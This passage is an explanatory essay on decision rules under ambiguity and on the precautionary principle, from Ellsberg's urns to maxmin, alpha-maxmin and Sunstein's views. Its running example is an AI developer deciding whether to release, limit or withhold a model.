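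A developer could also draw lots, giving everyone access with a probability of 18 percent and otherwise withholding the model. Its expected regret would be the same 180, and the figure would not depend on harm scaling with the number of users. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) compares such a lottery with a real split in a case where the data don't indicate which of two treatments is better and the best split is half and half. A coin toss that decides for everyone does as well as the split if the planner looks only at average regret. The split is better if the planner averages the square of regret, which gives large shortfalls more than proportional weight. For the release, the average squared regret in "unsafe" would be about 180,000 with the lottery and about 32,500 with a proportional split. The lottery is most needed when a single user could cause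 a catastrophe with the model, and the developer would then have an 18 percent chance of losing the full 1000 if the safeguards fail.

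## Sets of probabilities and alpha-maxmin, 1961 to today

Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret ignore probabilities, even when people know something about them. A safety team that can't say whether the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent or 6 percent may still have good reason to think it is below 20 percent. Since the 1960s, economists, philosophers and statisticians have developed rules that use this kind of partial knowledge by working with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Much of that work goes back to a puzzle about coloured balls.

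### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, but the player isn't told the mix in the other. The player bets on a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people did not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, yet most preferred the known urn whether the bet was on red or black. If these preferences came from probabilities, red and black would both have to be more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each urn.

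A second puzzle needs only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer a bet on "red" to a bet on "black", but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black is more likely than red, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. No single probability distribution fits both preferences, and together they violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which yellow should not affect either choice because it pays the same on both bets in each pair.

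The older rules also fail to explain the answers. Every bet in the table has a worst payoff of $0 and a best payoff of $100, so maximin and the Hurwicz rule rank them all equally, and minimax regret ranks the two bets in each pair equally. Ellsberg's respondents also did not feel obliged to treat the colours as equally likely, although Knight had expected anyone betting on such an urn to do so.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal, collected by his own admission under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". He was interested in how people reacted when he showed them the conflict. Some, including the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, said they would follow the postulates. Others violated them cheerfully, and a number of people who had felt committed to the postulates decided, after thinking it over, to keep their answers. Savage was one of these when Ellsberg last tested him. This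 shows that a careful person can fail Savage's consistency check and see no reason to change, though it doesn't show that the answers are right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports one of the less flattering explanations, from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who think that people bring to the urn a habit of suspecting anyone who offers them a bet. A player who may choose the colour can escape the first puzzle by tossing a fair coin to decide between red and black, which gives a 50 percent chance of winning from the unknown urn whatever is in it. This works because one bet wins exactly when the other loses. A developer choosing between Release, Limited release and Hold has no such pair of options, since none of the three does better as catastrophe becomes more likely.

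Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity. It depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent, so ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of evidence. This describes AI risk fairly well, because there are many test results and expert opinions, and they conflict.

### A set in place of a number

A set of probabilities contains every assignment of probabilities that the evidence allows. For the second urn, each member of the set gives red a chance of 1/3, black some chance between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the rest. The philosopher Levi, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), and the statistician Peter Walley, in a 1991 book, were among those who developed this idea into a theory of rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion, and the committee together represents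 one person's beliefs.

*Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) distinguishes two reasons for using a set of probabilities. A person may have a precise probability but be unable to state it precisely, or there may be no precise probability to state. Levi thought the second case was the interesting one. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that refusing to give a number can come from a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support one. Patient questioning might bring out a number that a safety team already has in mind, but if the evidence supports no number, the questioning will only produce an invented one.

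Each option has a range of expected values, one for each probability distribution in the set. The lowest is its lower expected value and the highest is its upper expected value. Walley interpreted the lower value as the most a person would pay for a gamble and the upper value as the least for which that person would sell it. At prices between the two, the person would neither buy nor sell.

For the release decision, suppose the developer and the regulator agree that the chance p of "unsafe" is between 0.1 and 20 percent. If the chance of "costly to withhold" is 10 percent, as before, the expected value is 100 − 1100p for Release, 69 − 220p for Limited release and −12 for Hold.

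| | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release | -120 | 98.9 |
| Limited release | 25 | 68.8 |
| Hold | -12 | -12 |

### The lowest-expectation rule

The best-known rule for sets of probabilities picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Here it picks Limited release, whose lowest expected value is 25. The rule also gives the usual answers to Ellsberg's second puzzle. It picks "red" over "black" because their lowest expected winnings are about $33 and $0, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" because theirs are about $67 and $33.

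Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989, derived the rule from conditions on a person's choices. Most of the conditions are familiar, such as a complete ranking of the options without cycles, but two are distinctive. The first is certainty-independence. If a person prefers one option to another, the preference must not reverse when each option is mixed with the same certain payoff, meaning that it is replaced by a lottery between that option and the payoff, with the same odds in both cases. Expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any option, but Gilboa and Schmeidler require it only for mixtures with certain payoffs, because mixing with an uncertain option can cancel out some of the uncertainty, as the coin toss does with red and black.

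The second condition, uncertainty aversion, extends Milnor's convexity condition from a fair coin to any lottery between two equally ranked options. Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had a set of probabilities and ranked each option by its lowest expected value across the set. If the set contains every possible probability assignment, the rule becomes Wald's maximin. But an observer infers the set from the person's choices, and the theorem does not tie it to the evidence. A very cautious person with good evidence could therefore choose the same way as a less cautious person with poor evidence.

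The rule avoids two of maximin's worst failures. Maximin ranked Limited release equal to the badly organised version that leaves out the hospitals' defenders. That version has an expected value of 63 − 220p, and its lowest value is 19, so it loses to the original's 25. Maximin also ranked all three options equally once a rival's model might cause a catastrophe worth -2000. Suppose all anyone knows about that state is that its chance is between 0 and 10 percent, and the other states keep their relative chances. Every option then has its lowest expected value at 10 percent, and Limited release still comes first, at -177.5, against about -211 for Hold and -308 for Release. The tie would return if the chance of the rival's catastrophe could be anything up to 100 percent, so the improvement depends on knowing something about that chance.

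### The dispute moves to the edge of the range

None of the three options improves as p rises, so each has its lowest expected value at the top of the range. The rule therefore gives the same answer as ordinary expected value with p set at the upper bound. The earlier break-even probabilities apply to this bound, so the rule selects Release if the bound is below 3.5 percent, Limited release if it is between 3.5 and 36.8 percent, and Hold if it is higher. People who could not agree on the probability of catastrophe still have to agree on the highest probability that anyone can credibly assign to it.

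This can be an easier question. A developer and a critic who put p at 1 and 15 percent may both accept 20 percent as a ceiling, and the rule then settles their dispute. But the rule also gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which opinions are credible. Someone who wants Hold needs only one respectable expert who says 40 percent, and a developer who wants Release has an incentive to argue that this expert doesn't count. The lower bound has no influence, so ranges of 0.1 to 20 percent and 19 to 20 percent lead to the same choice, although the evidence behind them would be very different.

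Ambiguity can also count against holding a model back. Hold has a single expected value here only because the example fixes the chance of "costly to withhold". If that chance could be anything from 5 to 30 percent, the lowest expected value of Hold would drop to -36, while that of Limited release would drop only to 23. The rule would then select Hold only if the upper bound on p passed about 47 percent, instead of 37. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), an AlphaGalileo press release about a climate-economy model, similarly reports that aversion to ambiguity about climate damage led to larger cuts in carbon emissions, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting led to smaller ones.

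Ellsberg had noticed a related bias towards the status quo. A rule that penalises ambiguity usually favours carrying on as before, because people tend to think they know the odds of doing so. He added that their confidence may rest on overlooking "some treacherous possibilities". In AI, it is unclear which option is the status quo. It is Release for a company that releases a model every few months, and probably Hold for a regulator with a licensing system.

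### Rules that may not pick a single option

Other rules use the set to discard bad options and stop there. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several of them with the lowest-expectation rule on a numerical example. Three are in common use:

- E-admissibility, which comes from Levi, keeps an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set.
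- Maximality keeps an option unless some other single option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.
- Interval dominance discards an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest.

All three discard Hold because Limited release is better throughout the range and its lowest value, 25, is above Hold's -12. They keep Release, which is best when p is below 3.5 percent, and Limited release, which is best above that.

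Adding options shows how the rules differ. Interval dominance keeps the badly organised Limited release because its values, from 19 to 62.8, overlap with those of the original. This is hard to defend, because the badly organised version is worse by 6 points whatever p is, and maximality rightly discards it. Now suppose the developer could release the model to any business that verifies its identity, with a payoff of 80 in "safe" and "costly to withhold" and -520 in "unsafe", giving an expected value of 80 − 600p. This option is better than Limited release when p is below about 2.9 percent and better than Release when p is above 4 percent, so no single option beats it for every p, and maximality keeps it. But it is never the best option, so E-admissibility discards it. A lottery with a 40 percent chance of Release and a 60 percent chance of Limited release has an expected value of 81.4 − 572p,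 which is higher than that of the new option for every p. A developer who is willing to draw lots therefore has no reason to choose the new option, but one who isn't could reasonably keep it as a compromise.

An obvious objection is that a developer must choose, and "either Release or Limited release" is not a decision. Levi would reply that the evidence does not settle the choice, so a rule that appears to settle it must rely on something other than the evidence. Such indecision also differs from finding the options equally good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but need not end indecision. If every payoff of Release rose by one point, both options would still be E-admissible.

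Levi allowed a second test for choosing among the options that pass the first. If the second test compares worst payoffs, Limited release wins, because its worst payoff is -150 and the other option's is -1000. The choice between the two then doesn't depend on the set of probabilities. A regulator who announced only that both options were permissible would in practice leave the choice to the developer.

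Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, connect the two families of rules. They call a choice objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the chooser that it is wrong. Under their axioms, a choice is objectively rational only if it has a higher expected value than the alternative under every probability in the set. If the range of probabilities were agreed, a regulator could defend Limited release over Hold to anyone on this basis, but not over Release.

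Gilboa and colleagues need a condition named Caution to get from there to the lowest-expectation rule. Under Caution, the chooser takes a certain option over an uncertain one unless every probability in the set favors the uncertain one. They describe this as a demanding assumption, and the example shows why. If the upper bound on p is 37 percent, Limited release is better than Hold at every value up to 36.8 percent, yet the rule chooses Hold because of the last fifth of a percentage point. One alternative they mention is to apply the rule to a smaller set than the evidence strictly allows, but then somebody has to decide which probabilities to leave out.

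### Alpha-maxmin

Another way to soften the rule is to give some weight to the top of the range as well. Alpha-maxmin scores each option by

α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value),

which is the Hurwicz rule applied to expected values instead of payoffs. With the range of 0.1 to 20 percent, Release scores 98.9 − 218.9α and Limited release scores 68.8 − 43.8α. Release comes first only if the pessimism weight α is below about 0.17. Hold never comes first, even for a complete pessimist.

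The apparent wide agreement on Limited release depends on the range as much as on α. If the upper bound on p were 5 percent, Release would come first for any α below about 0.70. For these three options, choosing α is equivalent to choosing a value of p within the range. An α of 0.17 gives the same scores as a p of 3.5 percent, the break-even probability. A regulator who declines to name a probability for lack of evidence but sets α at 0.3 is choosing as if p were about 6 percent.

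The economists Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proposed a foundation for the rule in 2004. From a person's choices, they wanted to infer a set of probabilities that measures how ambiguous the person finds the situation and, separately, a value of α that measures how the person feels about ambiguity. In 2011 Jürgen Eichberger and three colleagues found that this separation fails in the simplest setting, where the number of states is finite. The 2004 axioms then hold only when α is 0 or 1, which rules out every intermediate attitude.

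In the release example, suppose a regulator uses an α of 0.8 and a range of 0.1 to 20 percent for p. For options that do worse as p rises, the formula gives their expected value at a p of 16.0 percent. For options that do better as p rises, such as a crash programme of biological defences, it gives their expected value at a p of 4.1 percent. A second regulator who applies the lowest-expectation rule to a range of 4.1 to 16.0 percent would give every option the same score as the first, and so make the same choices. An observer therefore could not tell from those choices whether a regulator is moderately pessimistic about a wide range or completely pessimistic about a narrow one.

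In 2022, Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yves Le Yaouanq published a repair that uses information beyond a person's final choices. They borrow the two kinds of rationality from Gilboa and colleagues. The comparisons that the person regards as beyond dispute reveal the set, and the choices the person makes when forced to then reveal α. A public body could sensibly follow a similar procedure, first publishing the range and the comparisons that hold throughout it, then stating how much weight it gives to the bad end. Critics could then challenge its reading of the evidence and its attitude to risk separately.

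### Two ways to keep a best estimate

Alpha-maxmin does not account for where in the range the truth most probably lies, but Ellsberg's own rule does. It gives a weight ρ to the expected value under the chooser's best estimate and the rest to the lowest expected value, where ρ measures confidence in the estimate. Suppose the developer's best estimate of p is 2 percent and the range runs up to 20 percent. Under the best estimate, Release is worth 78 and Limited release 64.6, but the rule favors Release only if ρ is above about 0.92. A developer could thus believe that catastrophe is unlikely and that Release is the better bet, yet choose Limited release because the evidence for that belief is thin. Ellsberg insisted that such a person is conservative and not pessimistic, since they do not expect the worst.

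Ellsberg also anticipated the objection, from followers of Savage, that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so considering them again counts them twice. His imagined chooser answers that he would rely on the estimate if only pennies were at stake. This answer identifies the disagreement, though it doesn't prove anything: Savage thought a probability sums up everything relevant about the evidence, while Ellsberg thought it leaves out how much evidence there was.

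The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives a weight to every probability in the set. The chooser works out an option's expected value under each probability, passes it through a curve that makes losses count for more than equal gains, and averages the results using the weights. Suppose a regulator gives a weight of 90 percent to a p of 0.1 percent and a weight of 10 percent to a p of 20 percent. Without the curve, Release is worth 77 and Limited release 64. With the curve −e^(−x/50), where x is the expected value, and with the averages converted back into the original units, Release is worth about −10 and Limited release about 62.

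The model has no sudden jumps. Unless the curve is very steep, an extreme probability with very little weight has very little influence, so one maverick expert cannot impose Hold. But the regulator must say how likely each probability is, and under deep uncertainty those weights are no easier to defend than a single probability. The weights also imply a p of about 2.1 percent, and a follower of Savage will ask why the regulator doesn't just use that.

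### Whose pessimism?

A private investor can set α by temperament because they bear the losses. People outside the company that releases the model would bear most of the 1000 points lost in "unsafe". If α expresses an attitude to danger and not a fact, a developer that sets it imposes its own attitude on the public. A regulator has a better claim to set α, but still needs a reason to choose one value over another.

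People's actual preferences might supply that reason. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe aversion to ambiguity as ubiquitous in the real world, although some experiments have found it less common than researchers usually assume. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested people close to a real decision of this kind. They interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Of these, 43 were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups or research. Each person compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three other urns. The first held 100 balls in an unknown mix. For the second, one expert said all the balls were red and an equally good expert said all were black. For the third, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black. Participants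 could choose which colour to bet on, and a correct bet was worth €50, though only about one person in 50 would get to play for real money.

| Urn compared with the 50–50 urn | Preferred 50–50 | Indifferent | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mix | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| Two experts who disagree | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| Coin toss | 24 | 41 | 15 |

Of the participants, 57.5 percent avoided the unknown mix, 27.5 percent did not care and 15 percent sought it out. In a laboratory version with 189 students, 70 percent avoided it.

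The coin-toss urn tested whether people could calculate the odds. The chance of winning from it is exactly one half, so anyone who calculates correctly should be indifferent. If people avoided the unknown urn only because they were confused about chances, those who passed this test should have been indifferent there too, but many were not. Of the 58 policymakers who were not indifferent about the unknown urn, 24 had passed the test, as had 102 of the 150 such students. Berger and Bosetti conclude that aversion to ambiguity need not be a mistake, and that models used to advise governments should include it.

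The student results support the first part of that conclusion well, but the negotiator results are weaker evidence. Of the 30 negotiators who were not indifferent about the unknown mix, 23 also failed the coin-toss check, so confusion could still explain the answers of the people with the most influence over the outcome.

A regulator could not use even a perfect version of this experiment, free of arithmetical errors, to decide what α should be. The participants said which urn they preferred but not by how much, so their answers do not give a value of α. They were choosing for themselves, with €50 to gain and nothing to lose. More than two in five did not share the majority's attitude, and a regulator would still need a reason to let that attitude govern a decision that affects everyone.

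It may not even carry over to other behaviour. Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues, in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, had a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. A model based on the lowest-expectation rule predicted that people would contribute more when the chances were ambiguous, but on average ambiguity made no difference.

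### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people must have sharp probabilities, meaning single numbers. He imagined two bets on some hypothesis. The first loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person hears about both in advance and receives the offers one right after the other. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so turning both down must be a mistake, whatever the person believes about the hypothesis.

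Someone with a sharp probability never makes this mistake, because the first bet is worth taking if the probability is below 60 percent and the second if it is above 40 percent, so at least one is always worth taking. But if a person's range runs from 10 to 80 percent, the lowest expected value is -$5 for the first bet and -$7.50 for the second, and someone who applies the lowest-expectation rule to each bet separately rejects both. E-admissibility also permits both refusals, because each is best under some probability in the range.

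Government agencies could easily end up in the same position. Suppose one agency assesses a release that gains 15 if the safeguards hold and loses 10 if they fail, while another assesses a defence programme that gains 15 if the safeguards fail and loses 10 if they hold. If each agency applies the rule to its own proposal and uses the wide range, both will reject their proposals, although adopting both would guarantee a gain of 5.

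The natural reply is to judge the bets together. The lowest expected value of taking both is $5, which is better than the $0 from refusing both. Elga answered that once the person has refused the first bet, the second is the same as if it had been offered alone, and it is odd for that refusal to make refusing the second irrational. A defender of sets can accept this and say that refusing the second bet is not irrational, because the certain gain is no longer available. The person should have planned ahead, and the difficulty of sticking to such plans affects several rules for decisions over time.

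People who use sets of probabilities, unlike people with sharp probabilities, seem to have to consider related decisions together, which is a real disadvantage. But a regulator who arbitrarily picks 50 percent also avoids Elga's trap, and could lose hundreds of points in the release decision if that number is wrong.

### When evidence widens the range

New information can widen a set of probabilities whatever the information turns out to be, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose a developer is confident that p is exactly 2 percent. An outside auditor offers to say whether the safeguards will hold, but nobody knows the auditor's accuracy, which could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent and is the same for safe and unsafe models.

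If the auditor answers "unsafe" and is right 80 percent of the time, the new probability of "unsafe" is

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2),

or about 7.5 percent. If the auditor is right only 20 percent of the time, it is about 0.5 percent. If the answer is "safe", the same two figures come out in reverse order. Either way the developer goes from exactly 2 percent to a range of 0.5 to 7.5 percent.

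Before the audit, Release is worth 78 and Limited release 64.6, so the developer prefers Release. After it, with the probability of "costly to withhold" still set at 10 percent, the lowest expected value is about 17 for Release and 52 for Limited release. The developer therefore knows in advance that it will switch to Limited release whatever the audit finds. By its pre-audit values, switching loses 13.4 points, so it should be willing to pay to prevent the audit, even though the evidence is free. This is a serious problem for a rule meant for dangerous decisions.

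Part of the problem comes from looking only at the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a range of probabilities for one event omits information that the full set contains. Here the full set shows that a good auditor who says "unsafe" would have raised p, and that the same auditor saying "safe" would have lowered it. For any given quality of auditor, p still averages 2 percent across the two possible results. A developer who compared complete plans before the audit would find that "release whatever the auditor says" is worth 78 for every auditor, and could stay with that plan.

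One could also argue that the widening is right, because an answer from a source of unknown quality ought to unsettle people. But it is harder to see why "safe" and "unsafe" should unsettle them in the same direction. Dilation is a stronger objection to recalculating the lowest expectation after each piece of news than to using sets of probabilities. It matters for AI because many safety evaluations are of uncertain quality, and a regulator who recalculates after each one might end up discouraging them.

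### Sets in AI training and regulation

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply these ideas to AI systems themselves in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Developers commonly train language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and the person judging has to pick one even if they find the answers incomparable. The same person may then pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which looks irrational to a system that assumes a complete ranking. In the authors' model, an assistant always defers to a fully rational human but has less reason to defer to one who seems irrational. They conclude that training should let people decline to rank the answers, and that the assistant should keep track of its own uncertainty about what people want.

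Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, use sets of probabilities to study which rules a regulator can enforce when it can test a model but not look inside it. Under their scheme, a company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The amount each licence lets the company earn depends on the test results. The regulator wants companies that break the rule to expect to earn less than the fee, so that they stay away, and companies that comply to expect to earn more than the fee.

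They proved that a menu of this kind exists only if the forbidden patterns of test results form a closed, convex set, which means that any mixture of two forbidden patterns is also forbidden. Expected earnings from a mixture are the average of the earnings from its parts, so if neither part earns enough to cover the fee, the mixture doesn't either. Many ordinary rules fail this condition. For example, a rule might require a score of at least 75 percent on each of two tests. One model scores 60 and 100, another scores 100 and 60, and both fail. A company that sends half its queries to each model scores 80 on both tests and passes, without having improved either model. The regulator can prevent this by forbidding all such mixtures, but it will then turn away some companies that comply honestly.

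The convex set here describes what the rule forbids, not what the regulator believes about the chance of catastrophe. The scheme also needs test results that reveal whether a company complies, at least on average. It is much better suited to accuracy or fairness requirements, which a regulator can measure over thousands of queries, than to a safeguard that might fail once.

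## Precaution against catastrophe, 1971 to today

A regulator who uses the lowest-expectation rule but cannot set a credible upper limit on the chance of catastrophe is back to using maximin, which selects Hold in the release table. Hardly anyone thinks maximin is sensible for every choice. Since 1971, philosophers, economists and lawyers have argued about when it is reasonable to guard against the worst case, and some now apply their answers to AI.

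### Rawls's three conditions

The American philosopher John Rawls revived maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would occupy in it, a situation he called the original position. He thought they would choose as cautiously as if an enemy were going to assign them their place. But he did not recommend maximin as a general guide to uncertain choices. He found it attractive only where three conditions hold together:

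- The chooser has no reliable estimate of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the maximin option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls himself supplied an example that counts against maximin. One option pays either 0 or 1,000, and another pays either 0.001 or 1. Maximin selects the second because its worst outcome is better by 0.001, and it would do so even if the 1,000 were a billion. Rawls answered that such extremes cannot arise in the design of a whole society, because improving the prospects of the better-off also tends to improve those of the worst-off. A developer deciding whether to release an AI system has no similar assurance that its options will exclude such extremes.

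According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later said that the missing probabilities play only a minor role and that the other two conditions are crucial. He also stressed that the choice is grave and that nobody can repeat or renegotiate it. Releasing a model's weights is irrevocable in much the same way.

The release table only partly meets Rawls's conditions. We assume that nobody has reliable probabilities, and a payoff of -1000 is surely hard to accept, so there is a case against Release. The condition that the chooser care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is harder to meet. Hold guarantees only -120, and Release would yield 220 more than that in two of the three states. A developer that says it cares little about 220 points when a catastrophe is possible can hardly object to Limited release, whose worst payoff is only 30 points below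 what Hold guarantees. Rawls's conditions therefore count against Release but don't support Hold over Limited release.

### The job in Chicago

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought that maximin led to absurd decisions. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires catching a plane. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and that of flying is death, so under maximin the New Yorker must stay, however safe the plane and however good the job. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or get married. Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where maximising expected value would do about as well.

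The traveller cares a great deal about the better job and knows roughly how safe flying is, so the example does not meet Rawls's conditions. It confirms that maximin is often a bad rule, as Rawls himself had said.

The release table does not support Harsanyi's more general charge that a person who follows maximin necessarily acts as though the worst possibility had a probability of one or nearly one. If "costly to withhold" is impossible, Hold has a higher expected value than Limited release once the chance of "unsafe" passes about 32 percent, which is high but far from certain. A regulator should worry more that maximin would still select Hold if the chance of "unsafe" were one in a million.

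### Infinite risk aversion

Economists formalized that worry as an objection about risk aversion. A risk-averse person gives up some average gain to avoid a bad outcome, and a more risk-averse person gives up more. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, described concern with the worst outcome alone as an extreme form of risk aversion. Others, including Richard Musgrave, called it infinite risk aversion, because someone who follows maximin will give up any gain, however large, to make the worst outcome slightly better.

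*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) illustrates the complaint with a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives. Experts see a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger, so maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug. The same chance of "unsafe" would lower the expected value of Release by only about a hundredth of a point, but maximin would still reject Release.

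In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends maximin against the complaint that it gives up likely gains to avoid unlikely losses. He argues that the complaint depends on having probabilities, and that where nobody can assign any, nobody can say which gains or losses were likely. Sunstein accepts that the complaint succeeds when the regulator has a range of probabilities and all of them are small, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent. With that range and a 10 percent chance of "costly to withhold", Release is worth more than 99 points and Hold would be very hard to defend. His defense therefore works only where the evidence cannot establish a low upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

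Phillips-Robins denies that policymakers face cases in which they have no probabilities. Like Savage's followers, he thinks officials reveal implicit probabilities whenever they choose. Sunstein answers this kind of argument with the example of his two Labradors. The dogs make decisions about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, and an observer could infer probabilities from what they do, but this doesn't show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. His answer seems right, but it shows only that people can lack probabilities, not that they should follow maximin when they do.

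### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental law arrived at related ideas without decision theory. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage shall not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

This is a weak form of the precautionary principle, because it only removes an excuse for doing nothing. Under a strong form, uncertainty about serious harm is itself a reason to act. Some strong forms require stopping any activity whose possible harms people do not fully understand.

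Weak precaution stops a developer from arguing that it owes the public no safeguards until someone proves the model dangerous. But it does not select among Release, Limited release and Hold, and because it calls for "cost-effective" measures, the regulator must still weigh payoffs. The strongest versions of the principle can rule out all three options. They bar Release and Limited release because nobody fully understands either, and they also bar Hold if nobody fully understands what attackers will do to undefended hospitals.

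Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours. Even if they are right about the obligation, a state still has to work out whether Limited release is enough to meet it.

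One way to decide how much precaution is appropriate is to compare the harm from missing a real danger with the harm from a false alarm. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, says extra precaution is justified when the first mistake is worse than the second, and also lists severe and irreversible effects among the justifications. If the only choice is between Release and Hold, extra precaution is easy to justify, because missing the danger loses 1000 points, while a false alarm loses 100 in "safe" and 220 in "costly to withhold". Between Limited release and Hold, missing the danger loses 150 and a false alarm loses 70 or 180, so it is unclear which mistake is worse.

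### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a defensible principle between the weak and strong extremes in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He applied Rawls's three conditions to policy, arguing that when all of them hold, society should take precautions against the worst case. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is and the extra $50 matters little, choosing A would be foolhardy.

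Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. Without this requirement, anyone could stop any project by inventing a disaster. He thought climate change met all the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions.

Sunstein disputes the last claim because he thinks a serious attempt to eliminate the worst climate outcomes would raise energy prices enough to increase poverty and unemployment. He also notes that two earlier applications of this reasoning, to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. This is a useful warning for AI, because capable people judged those threats realistic, and a requirement of realism depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a different criticism,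 denying that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better, and that no single scale runs from weak precaution to strong.

### What the worst case costs to avoid

Sunstein considers four objections to maximin under uncertainty. Two are that it assumes infinite risk aversion and that uncertainty does not exist. The third is that the principle is trivial. Society should obviously spend a dollar to remove an uncertain danger, but actual disputes are about expensive precautions, where Rawls's condition about gains fails. The fourth, which Sunstein finds most forceful, is that pure uncertainty is rare. He accepts this for most regulation but adds that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

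For those cases he proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from -5 to 10 and another's from -6 to 15. Maximin selects the first. If the difference between -5 and -6 is a minor annoyance, the extra 5 points in the best case may well be worth more, but if it is a matter of life and death, maximin looks much better. The comparison requires no probabilities, but unlike maximin, it requires payoffs that measure how much better or worse one outcome is than another.

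The table below applies the two questions to Hold.

| Choosing Hold instead of | Improvement in the worst payoff | Loss in "safe" | Loss in "costly to withhold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 880 | 100 | 220 |
| Limited release | 30 | 70 | 180 |

Holding the model back looks like a good precaution compared with Release, but a poor one compared with Limited release. A supporter of Hold could fairly reply that its advantage in the "unsafe" case itself is 150 points, not 30. But 150 is not large compared with a possible loss of 180, and without probabilities there is no strong case for giving up Limited release.

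Sunstein's other test imagines a society with a limited budget that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 uncertain hazards, each of which might be catastrophic, and as many other hazards with known probabilities of 1 to 90 percent and outcomes from bad to extremely bad. It can eliminate any of them, but doing so is expensive. Under maximin, the society spends its money on the uncertain catastrophes first, and after eliminating even one it may have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90 percent chance of happening. An AI regulator with a few dozen expert evaluators has the same problem if someone can describe how each new model might lead to disaster.

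### Catastrophe on both sides

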